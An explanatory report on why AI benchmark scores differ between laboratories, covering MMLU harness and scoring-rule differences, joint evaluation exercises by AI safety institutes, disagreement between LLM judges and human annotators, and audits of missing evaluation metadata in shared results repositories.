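# Shared schemas and ontologies for comparing AI evaluation results across laboratories

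## Why two laboratories can report different scores for the same model

Organisations that build or oversee AI systems measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's developer usually publishes its own scores, and government institutes, companies and research groups often test the same model again. Here, "laboratory" means any organisation that runs an evaluation. Laboratories' scores for the same model often differ, and a reader who wants to know which of two models is more capable, or more dangerous, cannot easily tell whether a gap comes from the models or from the testing. Shared record formats and vocabularies, which health research has used for decades, are one proposed remedy, but how much they can help depends on why the scores differ.

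This section's example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. An *evaluation run* is one execution of a test on one model under one set of settings, such as a single pass through all the MMLU questions. The *protocol* is everything that fixes how the run goes, including the five solved examples that testers usually place before each MMLU question. A *harness* is the software that sends the questions to the model, collects the answers and scores them; lm-eval-harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, is a common one. The *construct* is the property that the test's designers want to measure, which for MMLU is breadth of knowledge. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop lm-eval-harness, point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language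 Models* (2024) that hardly anyone cares about a benchmark score for its own sake, because it stands in for an ability that is hard to define.

The protocol has more parts than a published score usually reveals. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score S of a model m as five nested steps:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, and P turns them into prompts. In I, the model responds to the prompts under settings such as a length limit. E extracts an answer from each response and scores it, and A averages the scores. The model is used only in I, so a laboratory can change the score without changing the model by altering any of the five components.

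Laboratories also keep records of their runs, and four more terms describe ways of making those records agree.

| Term | Definition | Example from an MMLU record |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A formal specification of the fields in a record, their types and which are required | Every record must have a numeric field "score" and a text field "harness" |
| Data dictionary | A list of variables with the definition, unit and permitted values of each | "Score" is the share of all questions answered correctly, from 0 to 1 |
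| Ontology | A vocabulary of defined concepts with stated relations between them | "US foreign policy" is a kind of "social science" |
| Mapping | A rule that turns a field, code or category of one source into one of another | Multiply a score of 0.637 by 100 to get a percentage |

The words "of all questions" in the dictionary entry matter because the averaging method affects the score. As Biderman and colleagues note, the official MMLU script averages over questions, and a laboratory that instead averages the 57 subject scores will get a result that differs by several percentage points.

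### One question, three implementations

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported an MMLU score of 63.4% for the largest model, LLaMA 65B. The LLaMA models scored far lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After users complained, the company's staff ran the same models through three programs, each described as an implementation of MMLU, and published the comparison in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

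One sample question is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option, A, is that it damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism. Option D, the shortest, is that it reduced global use of the US dollar.

The prompts looked almost alike. The original prompt, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, opened with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy, then gave the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". HELM, a harness from Stanford, kept the opening line and added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness omitted the opening line and added "Choices:" above the options.

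The rules for picking the model's answer differed more. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

- The original code compared the probabilities of just four tokens, the letters A to D, and took the highest. Letter A could win even if the model would sooner have written something else entirely.
- HELM let the model write. If its most probable next token was anything other than "A", the question counted as wrong.
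- EleutherAI's harness, in its version of January 2023, computed the probability of each complete option, letter and text together, and took the most probable.

For a complete option, the harness adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. With x for the prompt and y for an option made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

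Some invented numbers show how the rules can disagree. Suppose the model gives the correct letter, A, a probability of 0.20, each other letter 0.10, and some stray word 0.30. The original code marks the question right and HELM marks it wrong. Now ignore the letters and suppose that every word in every option is one token with a probability of 0.5. Option A has twelve words and a total log probability of −8.3; option D has eight words and a total of −5.5. The harness picks D and marks the question wrong. Option A would need an average probability of about 0.63 per word to match D's total, simply because it is longer. Dividing each total by the number of tokens removes this penalty for length, but a laboratory may not do this, or may not report whether it did.

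Hugging Face's results, converted here to percentages, include these:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Later writers quote these two figures, 63.7 and 48.8, for LLaMA 65B. (The post's text attributes 63.7 to the original code, but its table attributes it to HELM.) The ranking of the models also changes. Falcon 40B scores higher than both LLaMA models under EleutherAI's harness and lower than both under the other two programs. The harness also moves scores in different directions. It lowers LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points but raises GPT-NeoX 20B's by more than seven, from roughly the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test to a score that looks like modest knowledge.

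The scoring rule's share of the 15 points is less certain than retellings of the case suggest, because the prompt changed along with the rule and there was also a software fault. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, users traced part of the problem to the way the harness split prompts and answers into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One user estimated that later code would add about five points on average to the scores of LLaMA-based models, and gave 63.7 as the corrected score for LLaMA 65B, but neither the thread nor the post separates the effects of the three causes. EleutherAI's contributors meanwhile rewrote the MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated its ranking.

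That discrepancy is in the past, but the problem persists. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one model at the same nominal settings through lm-eval-harness, HELM and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. The scores spanned 21.7 points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias. Gaps are usually smaller. When Berriche and colleagues compared probability-based scoring with scoring of generated answers on cybersecurity tests, the median difference among the models affected was 2.8 points, although the largest was 40.9. A reader who sees only two laboratories' scores cannot tell whether the testing method had a small or a large effect on them.

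### Format, meaning and measurement

An analyst who wants to compare the two laboratories' LLaMA records has to consider three levels of comparability, and different tools help with each.

The lowest is *format*, or whether the records can be read together at all. Often they can't. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 reporting formats in the public results it collected. A schema solves this by putting the same facts in the same fields. The schema proposed in the paper keeps both LLaMA scores, each with a field that names its harness. The analyst then knows that different software produced 63.7 and 48.8, but still has to decide what to do about the difference.

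Scores can also differ in *meaning*, when fields with the same name stand for different things. One example is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues compared two common programs that report it. Both start from the same total error L, but one divides L by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words before taking the exponential, so Llama 2 7B scores 5.47 in the first and 8.79 in the second. Data dictionaries and ontologies address this by defining token perplexity and word perplexity separately and stating how they relate. In this case, anyone with the token and word counts can convert exactly between the two, because L is the same in both. Word perplexity equals token perplexity raised to the power of tokens divided by words.

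The word "harness" needs the same treatment. Biderman and colleagues use it for the testing software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses it for the software that lets a model act as an agent by supplying tools and managing its memory, which many people call a scaffold. Two laboratories could therefore fill in a "harness" field accurately but describe different kinds of software. This ambiguity matters because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with one scaffold and 55.4% with another.

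*Measurement* is the hardest level. Two scores match here only if they measure the same property on the same scale. The LLaMA scores fail this test even after the other two problems are solved. Both are the share of MMLU questions answered correctly, from 0 to 1, and one dictionary entry covers them, but they differ in what counts as an answer. HELM's rule requires a model to know the fact and to reply with a bare letter, while the original code does not require the second skill. The test's designers decide whether that skill is part of the construct, and they seldom intend it to be. Berriche and colleagues reviewed eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found none that treated compliance with an answer format as part of what it measured.

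Statistical conversion, or linking, addresses this level. An analyst takes models tested under both protocols, estimates how the two sets of scores relate, and uses that relation to convert the scores of models tested under only one. A conversion that always turns higher scores into higher scores preserves the models' ranking, so it cannot be right about both models when the protocols rank them differently. In the LLaMA case, EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 30B, and the original code ranked it below. Such a conversion can at best be right on average, and the analyst should report its error.

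### Agreeing beforehand, converting afterwards, testing in one place

Harmonisation means making results comparable, and it can happen before or after the tests. In *prospective* harmonisation, the laboratories agree on a protocol first, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) discussed after a joint pilot test. For MMLU, they would agree on the prompt, the five examples, the scoring rule and the averaging method. This is the surest way to get comparable measurements, but it cannot be applied to scores already published, and some laboratories may lack the access they need to follow the protocol. Many companies offer their models only through an online interface that does not expose the token probabilities used by the original MMLU scoring rule. The developer can then apply that rule to its own model, but an outside laboratory cannot.

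*Retrospective* harmonisation converts existing records, so it depends on what the laboratories kept. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored outputs, from re-generation, which needs new outputs from the model. An analyst with the probabilities of the four answer letters from a HELM run could apply the original rule to them without running the model again. Re-scoring cannot correct for a different prompt, because nobody knows how the model would have answered a question it never received. If only the average score survives, the only option is statistical conversion.

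A different strategy is for one organisation to test all the models itself rather than use other people's results, so that there is only one protocol. The Open LLM Leaderboard did this, as did Stanford's researchers with HELM. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives developers' non-standard prompting as one reason for this approach, and publishes every prompt and prediction.

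The central tester needs access to the models, however. Google never released PaLM for others to run, so Touvron and colleagues had to compare its published MMLU score of 69.3% with their own model's 63.4%. The gap is about six points, and the choice of testing program could apparently shift an MMLU score by fifteen. Central testing is also expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running the roughly 230,000 pairings of model and benchmark in their collection would cost about $221,000, assuming a mid-priced model, short questions and a second model as grader. The estimate excludes tests of agents, which cost far more.

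A single protocol may also suit some models better than others. Biderman and colleagues tested models on ARC, a set of school science questions, using both lettered options, as in MMLU, and "cloze" prompts, where the program ranks possible completions. On the easy questions, GPT-NeoX 20B scored 72.4% with cloze prompts and 26.5%, about the level of guessing, with lettered options. On the hard questions, Mistral 7B scored higher with lettered options (72.4%) than with cloze prompts (50.1%). A central tester therefore has to pick one style or report both.

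## Tests repeated by several laboratories

The most direct way to measure how much the way a test is run affects a score is to have different groups run the same test on the same model. Government institutes that test AI have organised three joint exercises of this sort since 2024, and the schema project *Every Eval Ever* has re-run a set of published tests to compare the results item by item.

### The 2024 pilot

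In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which all three belonged, chose benchmarks on which good models already scored highly, because it wanted to study the testing procedure rather than the model. All three ran GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about a passage, including some whose answers are not in it. The teams recorded their settings, met weekly and used two evaluation harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot.

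| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | SQuAD2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

The GSM8K protocols looked almost the same. All three institutes put eight solved examples before each question and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The US and Singapore institutes even used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US one. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes, which were the limit on the number of tokens the model could write and the parser that extracts the final answer from the model's text.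 A model that reaches the limit halfway through its working never gives an answer, and a parser written for "1200" might reject "$1,200". Singapore's corrected score was 6.3 points higher than its first, a difference of about 83 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's public test set. The Network did not report how many points each cause accounted for.

The UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points. Whether this is more than luck depends on what ± means, which the Network did not define. The usual formula for the standard error of a share p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 1,319, it gives 0.61 points for the UK score and 0.51 for the US score, which round to the published figures. So ± almost certainly means one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. (The same formula roughly reproduces the SQuAD2.0 figures, using the 11,873 questions in that benchmark's public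 development set.)

If the two institutes had drawn separate random sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.61² + 0.51²), or 0.80 points. The gap is twice that, and luck alone would produce one as large about 5% of the time. But the institutes presumably asked the same questions, so only the questions on which their results differed are informative. Let b be the number that only the UK run got wrong, and c the number that only the US run got wrong. The test statistic is

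z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and values above 1.96 are conventionally significant. The scores imply about 69 wrong answers in the UK run and 48 in the US run, so b − c is 21. If no question defeated both runs, b + c is 117 and z is 1.9. If every question that defeated the US run also defeated the UK run, b + c is 21 and z is 4.6. Some questions are probably hard enough, or badly enough worded, to defeat both, so the gap probably does exceed sampling error. The solved examples may explain it: the UK institute apparently used different ones, while the two institutes that shared theirs ended 0.2 points apart. Anyone with the instance-level data (the prompt, answer and score for each question) could calculate z exactly, but the Network published only averages.

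The institutes deliberately used different protocols on SQuAD2.0. The US institute, which had spent extra time tuning its prompts, obtained an F1 score 9.4 points higher than the UK's (F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one). The gap is far larger than sampling error, but its cause is unclear because the US prompt added both written reasoning and stricter instructions. Singapore's protocol had fewer listed differences from the UK's, mainly the use of four examples rather than none, and its score was 4.2 points higher than the UK's. The Network suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies, and discussed having laboratories register their protocols before testing.

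### One laboratory runs, many score

The institutes divided the work differently for the second exercise, which the Network presented in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts tested whether the models would assist with crime, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and whether they would resist attempts to trick them. Another model, the judge, decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers at the institutes then labelled the same answers. Japan and Australia also re-ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups, but the main findings rest on a single Singapore run per language, so the exercise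 mostly shows how changing the scorer affects the results.

The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. Japan's institute published the counts behind its comparison for one of the datasets, with 400 answers per model:

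| Model | Unacceptable answers: humans | Unacceptable answers: judge | Refusals: humans | Refusals: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 152 | 67 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 224 | 150 |

The judge's only errors were to label answers acceptable when the annotators had labelled them unacceptable. By the human labels, 79.8% of Model 1's answers and 92.5% of Model 2's were acceptable, a gap of almost 13 points. By the judge's labels, 89.8% and 97.3% were acceptable, a gap of 7.5 points. A laboratory that relied on the judge would have made both models look safer and the difference between them look smaller.

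Even the disagreement rate is ambiguous. In the Japanese counts, judge and humans disagreed about acceptability in 7% of cases and about refusal in 20%. France's institute likewise reports 97% agreement on acceptability but 8% disagreement on refusals in two of its datasets. Vij and colleagues define the discrepancy rate as the share of cases where judge and human labels differ, but they don't specify which label, so the 18.9% could refer to either kind of disagreement. A one-line data dictionary entry naming the label would have prevented this ambiguity.

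The human labels also have limits as a standard. Japan's institute noted that its annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made the two sets of labels agree more, and most languages had few annotators. Canada's institute annotated the Cantonese answers with Canadian residents in mind, and T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test for copyright infringement could not do so. Translation sometimes changed the question. One prompt asked the model to translate "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version had "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word.

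The exercise also included a cybersecurity test, which went more smoothly. The members first agreed on prompts and on Inspect as the common harness. The UK institute then ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, and the others analysed the logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this reduced the need to reconcile logs and interpretations afterwards, as the members had done after the pilot, but it does not say how much time it saved.

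### Agents, with one setting changed at a time

The third exercise, which the Network announced in July 2025, tested models as agents, which use tools over many steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. In one half of the exercise, Singapore's institute ran 156 tasks on fraud and the leaking of sensitive information in each of nine languages, and institutes again annotated the results. The average pass rate was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

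Those rates are higher than in the multilingual exercise, and agents' behaviour may well be harder to judge. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which annotators marked as a failure and some judges as a pass. But the models and tasks had also changed, and the organisers now kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so annotators had less opportunity to follow them. A low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, because only outright refusal counted as a pass on a malicious task, while an agent could fail a vague but harmless task by being unable to work the tools. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate rate for each type of task.

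The other half came closer to a controlled experiment. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). They all started with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Each then varied some settings while holding the others constant.

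| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Model E did worse above 0.85; Model F changed little |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no gain for Model E on Cybench |
| Extra reasoning instructions or a solved example | No significant effect overall; average Intercode scores fell by 1 to 6 points |
| Python or command-line tool removed | No significant effect overall, but much higher token use |

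Seah and colleagues think Model F may have been less sensitive to temperature than Model E because of its other settings. These restricted F to the 64 most probable tokens at each step, and to a subset of those that together held 95% of the probability, while E had no such restriction. If they are right, an analyst whose record listed only the temperature would mistake an effect of the settings for a difference between the models. Korea's institute found no notable effect of temperature on another model in the fraud and leakage tasks.

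The effect of a token limit is harder to generalise about. In the pilot, a limit helped to lower Singapore's score. Here, Model E hit its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance hardly helped because the model tended to repeat itself rather than make progress. An analyst who knew only that a run had hit its limit could not work out how much the limit had lowered the score.

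The score also depended on how the ten attempts at each task were summarized. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. Averaging the attempts would give a much lower score than counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, even though both calculations use the same logs.

Even if the institutes' scores had agreed, they could still have been wrong, because the institutes used the same faulty benchmarks. One Intercode prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages flagged possible faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, though a more capable model might have worked around such faults. The statistical model that Seah and colleagues chose has terms for temperature, prompts, tools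 and token limits but none for which institute ran the test, so it cannot be used to tell whether institutes obtained different results under the same settings.

### Comparing repeats item by item

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, converted their results and the official public ones to one schema, and checked whether each item had received the same score both times. Comparing individual items reveals differences that an average can hide, because two runs can have the same average but fail different questions.

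On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, which is about what Batzner and colleagues would expect from randomness in the models' outputs. Two other benchmarks had faults that no reader could have spotted from the totals:

- Entity-Matching asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the re-run followed the same HELM recipe but selected different listings, because the order of rows had changed somewhere in the data-processing software. With no items in common, the two scores were not comparable at all.
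- On a test of synthetic reasoning, the official outputs of one model, Pythia, were blank, so they scored zero. In the re-run the same model wrote answers and got low scores, but not zeros. The original zeros therefore recorded a fault in how the model had been served, not a lack of ability.

Batzner and colleagues still found smaller disagreements after accounting for these. They note that a common schema makes such mismatches visible but does not always show the cause, especially if the original laboratory did not record how it served the model.

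Scores can also disagree without a second run, as with the perplexities of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for Llama 2 7B. Batzner and colleagues give both measures for a second model, OPT-6.7B, which scores 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. The ratios of the logarithms of the two perplexities imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama and 1.05 for OPT. Because the models split text into tokens differently, a correction that works for one gives the wrong answer for the other. Llama has the lower, better perplexity on both measures, but its lead shrinks from 5.4 per token to 3.5 per word. Comparing Llama's word perplexity with OPT's token perplexity would give a lead of only 2.1.

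### The same prompt, or the best prompt for each model

Laboratories could remove many of these differences by giving every model identical prompts, but evaluators disagree about whether they should. The SQuAD2.0 result is a good argument for identical prompts, because they would prevent developers from using different prompts to favor their own models. Different prompting helped move one model's score by more than nine points, so a developer could create a lead of similar size by tuning prompts for its own model and giving a competitor's model basic ones.

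Giving every model the same prompt can understate the ability of a model that the prompt does not suit, as lettered options did with GPT-NeoX 20B. Such an underestimate can be dangerous, for example when an institute is testing whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, because some users will try many prompts. The institute therefore needs *elicitation*, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. But elicitation can inflate a score if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until it fits the particular test questions.

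The institutes answered in July 2026 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published by the same network under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The paper separates scoring outputs from generating them. Evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but how far they standardise prompts and inference settings should depend on the purpose. To find out whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model, they should hold prompts and settings constant. To find out what a model is capable of, they should look for conditions that suit it. To predict how a model will perform in a customer-service product, they should use prompts that resemble those of real customers.

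Under the guidance, evaluators should divide the test items into separate sets to keep elicitation from biasing the results. They explore on a handful of items, typically tune prompts on 70–80%, and report results only for the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at while tuning. They should also record what they tried and discarded.

This division would have helped in the pilot. Output parsing is part of scoring, so the institutes should have removed the differences in it whatever their aim. The token limit is part of generation, so the right limit depends on whether they wanted to compare models under a fixed budget or find out how well Llama could do maths.

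However, identical scoring can treat models unequally. In the Japanese counts, one judge using one set of criteria missed 40 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable answers and 19 of Model 2's 30, so its error rate depended on the model. The guidance therefore calls for checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample, and the Japanese results suggest doing this separately for each model. Elicitation can also be unequal, because two laboratories that both want a model's best performance may stop tuning at different points. Each then reports a lower bound on what the model can do, and the difference between them may reflect only the hours that each laboratory spent.

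The joint exercises cannot show how often errors like Singapore's 6.3-point error occur in published scores. The institutes chose the models and benchmarks for convenience, and the participants were willing to open their logs to each other. Singapore's error came to light because two other teams had run the same test and could read its transcripts. If Singapore's institute had worked alone, it might well have published 89.9, and the number would not have looked wrong. Estimating how common such errors are requires a sample of results that laboratories published without this kind of checking.

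## Audits of published evaluation results

Two projects collected published results on a large scale in 2026, though both mostly counted missing information rather than wrong scores. One is the public repository that Batzner and colleagues built around their schema, Every Eval Ever, which held about 230,000 results in 31 formats by May 2026. The other, Evaluation Cards, takes results from that repository, adds descriptions of the benchmarks, and flags information that a reader would need but cannot find. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, analyse its contents as of June 2026, when it had 101,955 results for 5,816 models. (Their abstract gives 101,843 results, but the body of the paper and the project's website both give the higher figure.)

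Both projects belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. They share data and several authors, so agreement between their findings is not independent confirmation.

### How often a record names the platform

Averaged across formats, 100% of Batzner and colleagues' records name the model and 96% link to the benchmark's source. Fields describing how the test was run are filled in much less often. Temperature and the output token limit each appear in 23% of records, and the inference platform (the service that ran the model, such as OpenAI's or Google's) appears in 27%.

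Yet Batzner and colleagues also report that the platform is missing or "unknown" in 98% of all rows. Both figures can be true because they are different kinds of average. For the 27%, they calculated the share of rows that name a platform within each format, then averaged the 31 shares. For the 98%, they pooled all the rows. If format k has n_k rows and a share f_k of them name a platform, the two averages are:

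format-weighted = (f₁ + … + f₃₁) / 31

row-weighted = (n₁f₁ + … + n₃₁f₃₁) / (n₁ + … + n₃₁)

The repository's published counts add up to 2,383 rows with a named platform out of 229,572, so a reader who picks a result at random has about a 1% chance of learning where the model ran. The 27% is higher because it gives each format equal weight, however many rows it has. If one format had 9,900 rows, all without a named platform, and another had 100 rows, all with one, the format-weighted average would be 50% and the row-weighted average 1%. The 27% is still useful for understanding how a typical reporting format works.

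About 71% of the rows come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research preprints, so the row-weighted figure mostly reflects how results from papers reach the repository. The figure would still be low without alphaXiv, because even if every row with a named platform came from another source, those rows would make up only 3.6% of the remaining 67,000.

Details of an evaluation can also be lost after publication. Reuel and colleagues print a record of GPT-4o's results on a HELM test suite that lists both the platform and the version of HELM as "unknown". Stanford publishes detailed logs of its MMLU runs on HELM, but this record came from a web file of summary scores. A blank field could mean that the laboratory withheld the setting, that it published the setting elsewhere, or that whoever copied the score left it out. The data don't show which of these happened, so they don't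 justify the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide in treating each undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

### Settings needed to run a test again

Reuel and colleagues count combinations of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric, such as GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They flag a combination if the temperature or token limit is missing. For tests of agents, they also require the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one required setting.

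The token limit is missing from 95.6% of these combinations and temperature from 93.9%, so at least 95.6 + 93.9 − 96.5 = 93.0% lack both. Results from agent tests never include the plan or the limits. This is a serious gap because changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on a programming benchmark by almost ten points.

The criterion is lenient in some ways and too strict in others. A test can pass without a record of the prompt, the random seed or the rule for extracting answers, even though the programs that gave LLaMA conflicting MMLU scores used different prompts and answer rules. The criterion could also flag a result from the original MMLU code for not recording the temperature, which has no effect there because that code never has the model write an answer.

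The completeness of a record does not prove whether its score is right. Singapore's institute recorded its settings in the 2024 pilot, but its first GSM8K score was still 6.3 points too low. The 96.5% figure does mean that, for almost all of these scores, a reader could not repeat the test from the collection's record alone.

Reuel and colleagues compared developers with outsiders on 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results. Developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders' records only 16.6%, equivalent to about 60 of 360 fields at two settings per pair. Because the pairs were the same, a difference in which benchmarks each side reports can't explain the gap. Some of it could still reflect how the records entered the repository rather than how open each side was. An outsider's score may come from a harness log, from which a converter copies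 the settings automatically, while a developer's score may come from a table in a launch announcement.

*AGENT-O* (2026) found a similar weakness in another field. It scored 279 papers on AI agents for healthcare and found reporting on provenance and reproducibility incomplete in 78.1% of the papers to which it applied, compared with 25.8% for reporting on the evaluation. The 78.1% includes 189 papers that gave part of the information on provenance and reproducibility and only 28 that gave none. The 96.5% also includes partial reporting, because one missing setting is enough to flag a result.

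The Evaluation Cards website has changed since the paper. A later, undated version of its homepage, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives a lower rate of missing settings, and the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* has a longer list of the settings that count.

| | Paper, June 2026 | Later version of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 134,652 |
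| Share missing at least one setting | 96.5% | 78% |
| Settings that count | Temperature, token limit; for agents also harness, plan and limits | Decoding, reasoning budget, output length, harness and version, context handling, test set, attempts |
| Divergence between reporting parties | 51.9% of 181 groups | 21%, base not given |

The fall from 96.5% to 78% does not show that laboratories have become more open. A longer list should make gaps more common, other things being equal, but most of the combinations are new, and the site now counts only the settings that apply to each test. Neither page separates these effects.

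### Why the median benchmark scores 10.7%

Reuel and colleagues also measure how well each benchmark is documented, using 28 fields that cover such matters as its goals, the construct, the scoring rules and known limitations. The completeness of a benchmark is the average over the fields:

C = (s₁ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Here s is 1 for a filled field, 0 for an empty one, and a fraction for one that is partly filled. The median across 635 benchmarks is 10.7%, or 3/28.

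Much of this figure comes from the way the documentation was collected, so it does not show that benchmark designers explain almost nothing about their tests. Most of the fields depend on a benchmark card, which a program drafts with a language model from online repositories and papers. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The other 424 make up two-thirds of the total, so the median very probably falls among them, however good the carded benchmarks are. In the results for GPT-5, the 64 benchmarks with cards averaged 93%, and the rest averaged 11%. A benchmark without a card may still have a long and careful paper that the program has not yet processed.

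Even the best-documented benchmarks seem unable to score above 26 of 28, or 93%, because two fields were empty for every benchmark: a link to a preregistered plan and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained. MMLU-Pro scored this maximum. Evaluation Cards introduced the maintenance note as a new, voluntary field, so its absence is weak evidence about past practice. A high completeness score can also make a benchmark look better documented than it is, because the program checks whether the information in a card is accurate but not whether it includes what matters most.

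### When more than one party reports a score

Most published scores have nothing to be checked against. Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% have results from only one party. For the rest, Reuel and colleagues flag a disagreement if the highest and lowest scores for the same metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range:

(highest − lowest) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

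They give two very different rates of disagreement:

| Base | Number | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and benchmark with several reporting parties | About 900 | 7.2% |
| Metric groups with scores from several organisations | 181 | 51.9% (94 groups) |

The two rates have different denominators, although Reuel and colleagues introduce the higher one with the word "equivalently". A metric group contains scores for one model on one benchmark, with the same split and metric, so the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the 900 model-benchmark pairs. For the other 700 or more, several parties reported results, but apparently none that could be compared directly. This can happen when HELM calls its MMLU-Pro metric "COT correct" and another organisation calls its metric "accuracy", because Evaluation Cards treats them as different metrics. Such pairs can never be flagged,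 but they are included in the denominator of the 7.2% rate. About 65 pairs were flagged, so the rate among pairs with comparable scores would be at least 65 out of 181, or about 36%.

The 7.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often two organisations disagree when they measure the same thing. The 51.9% is a better guide, but it is based on few groups, and they are not a random sample, because several organisations will tend to report on the same model and benchmark when both are popular.

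Some disagreements between reported scores are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations report GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Other disagreements may come from errors in the collection. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reports 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the example does not name one, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Benchmark names were matched correctly in only 77.4% of a sample, which could create other false disagreements.

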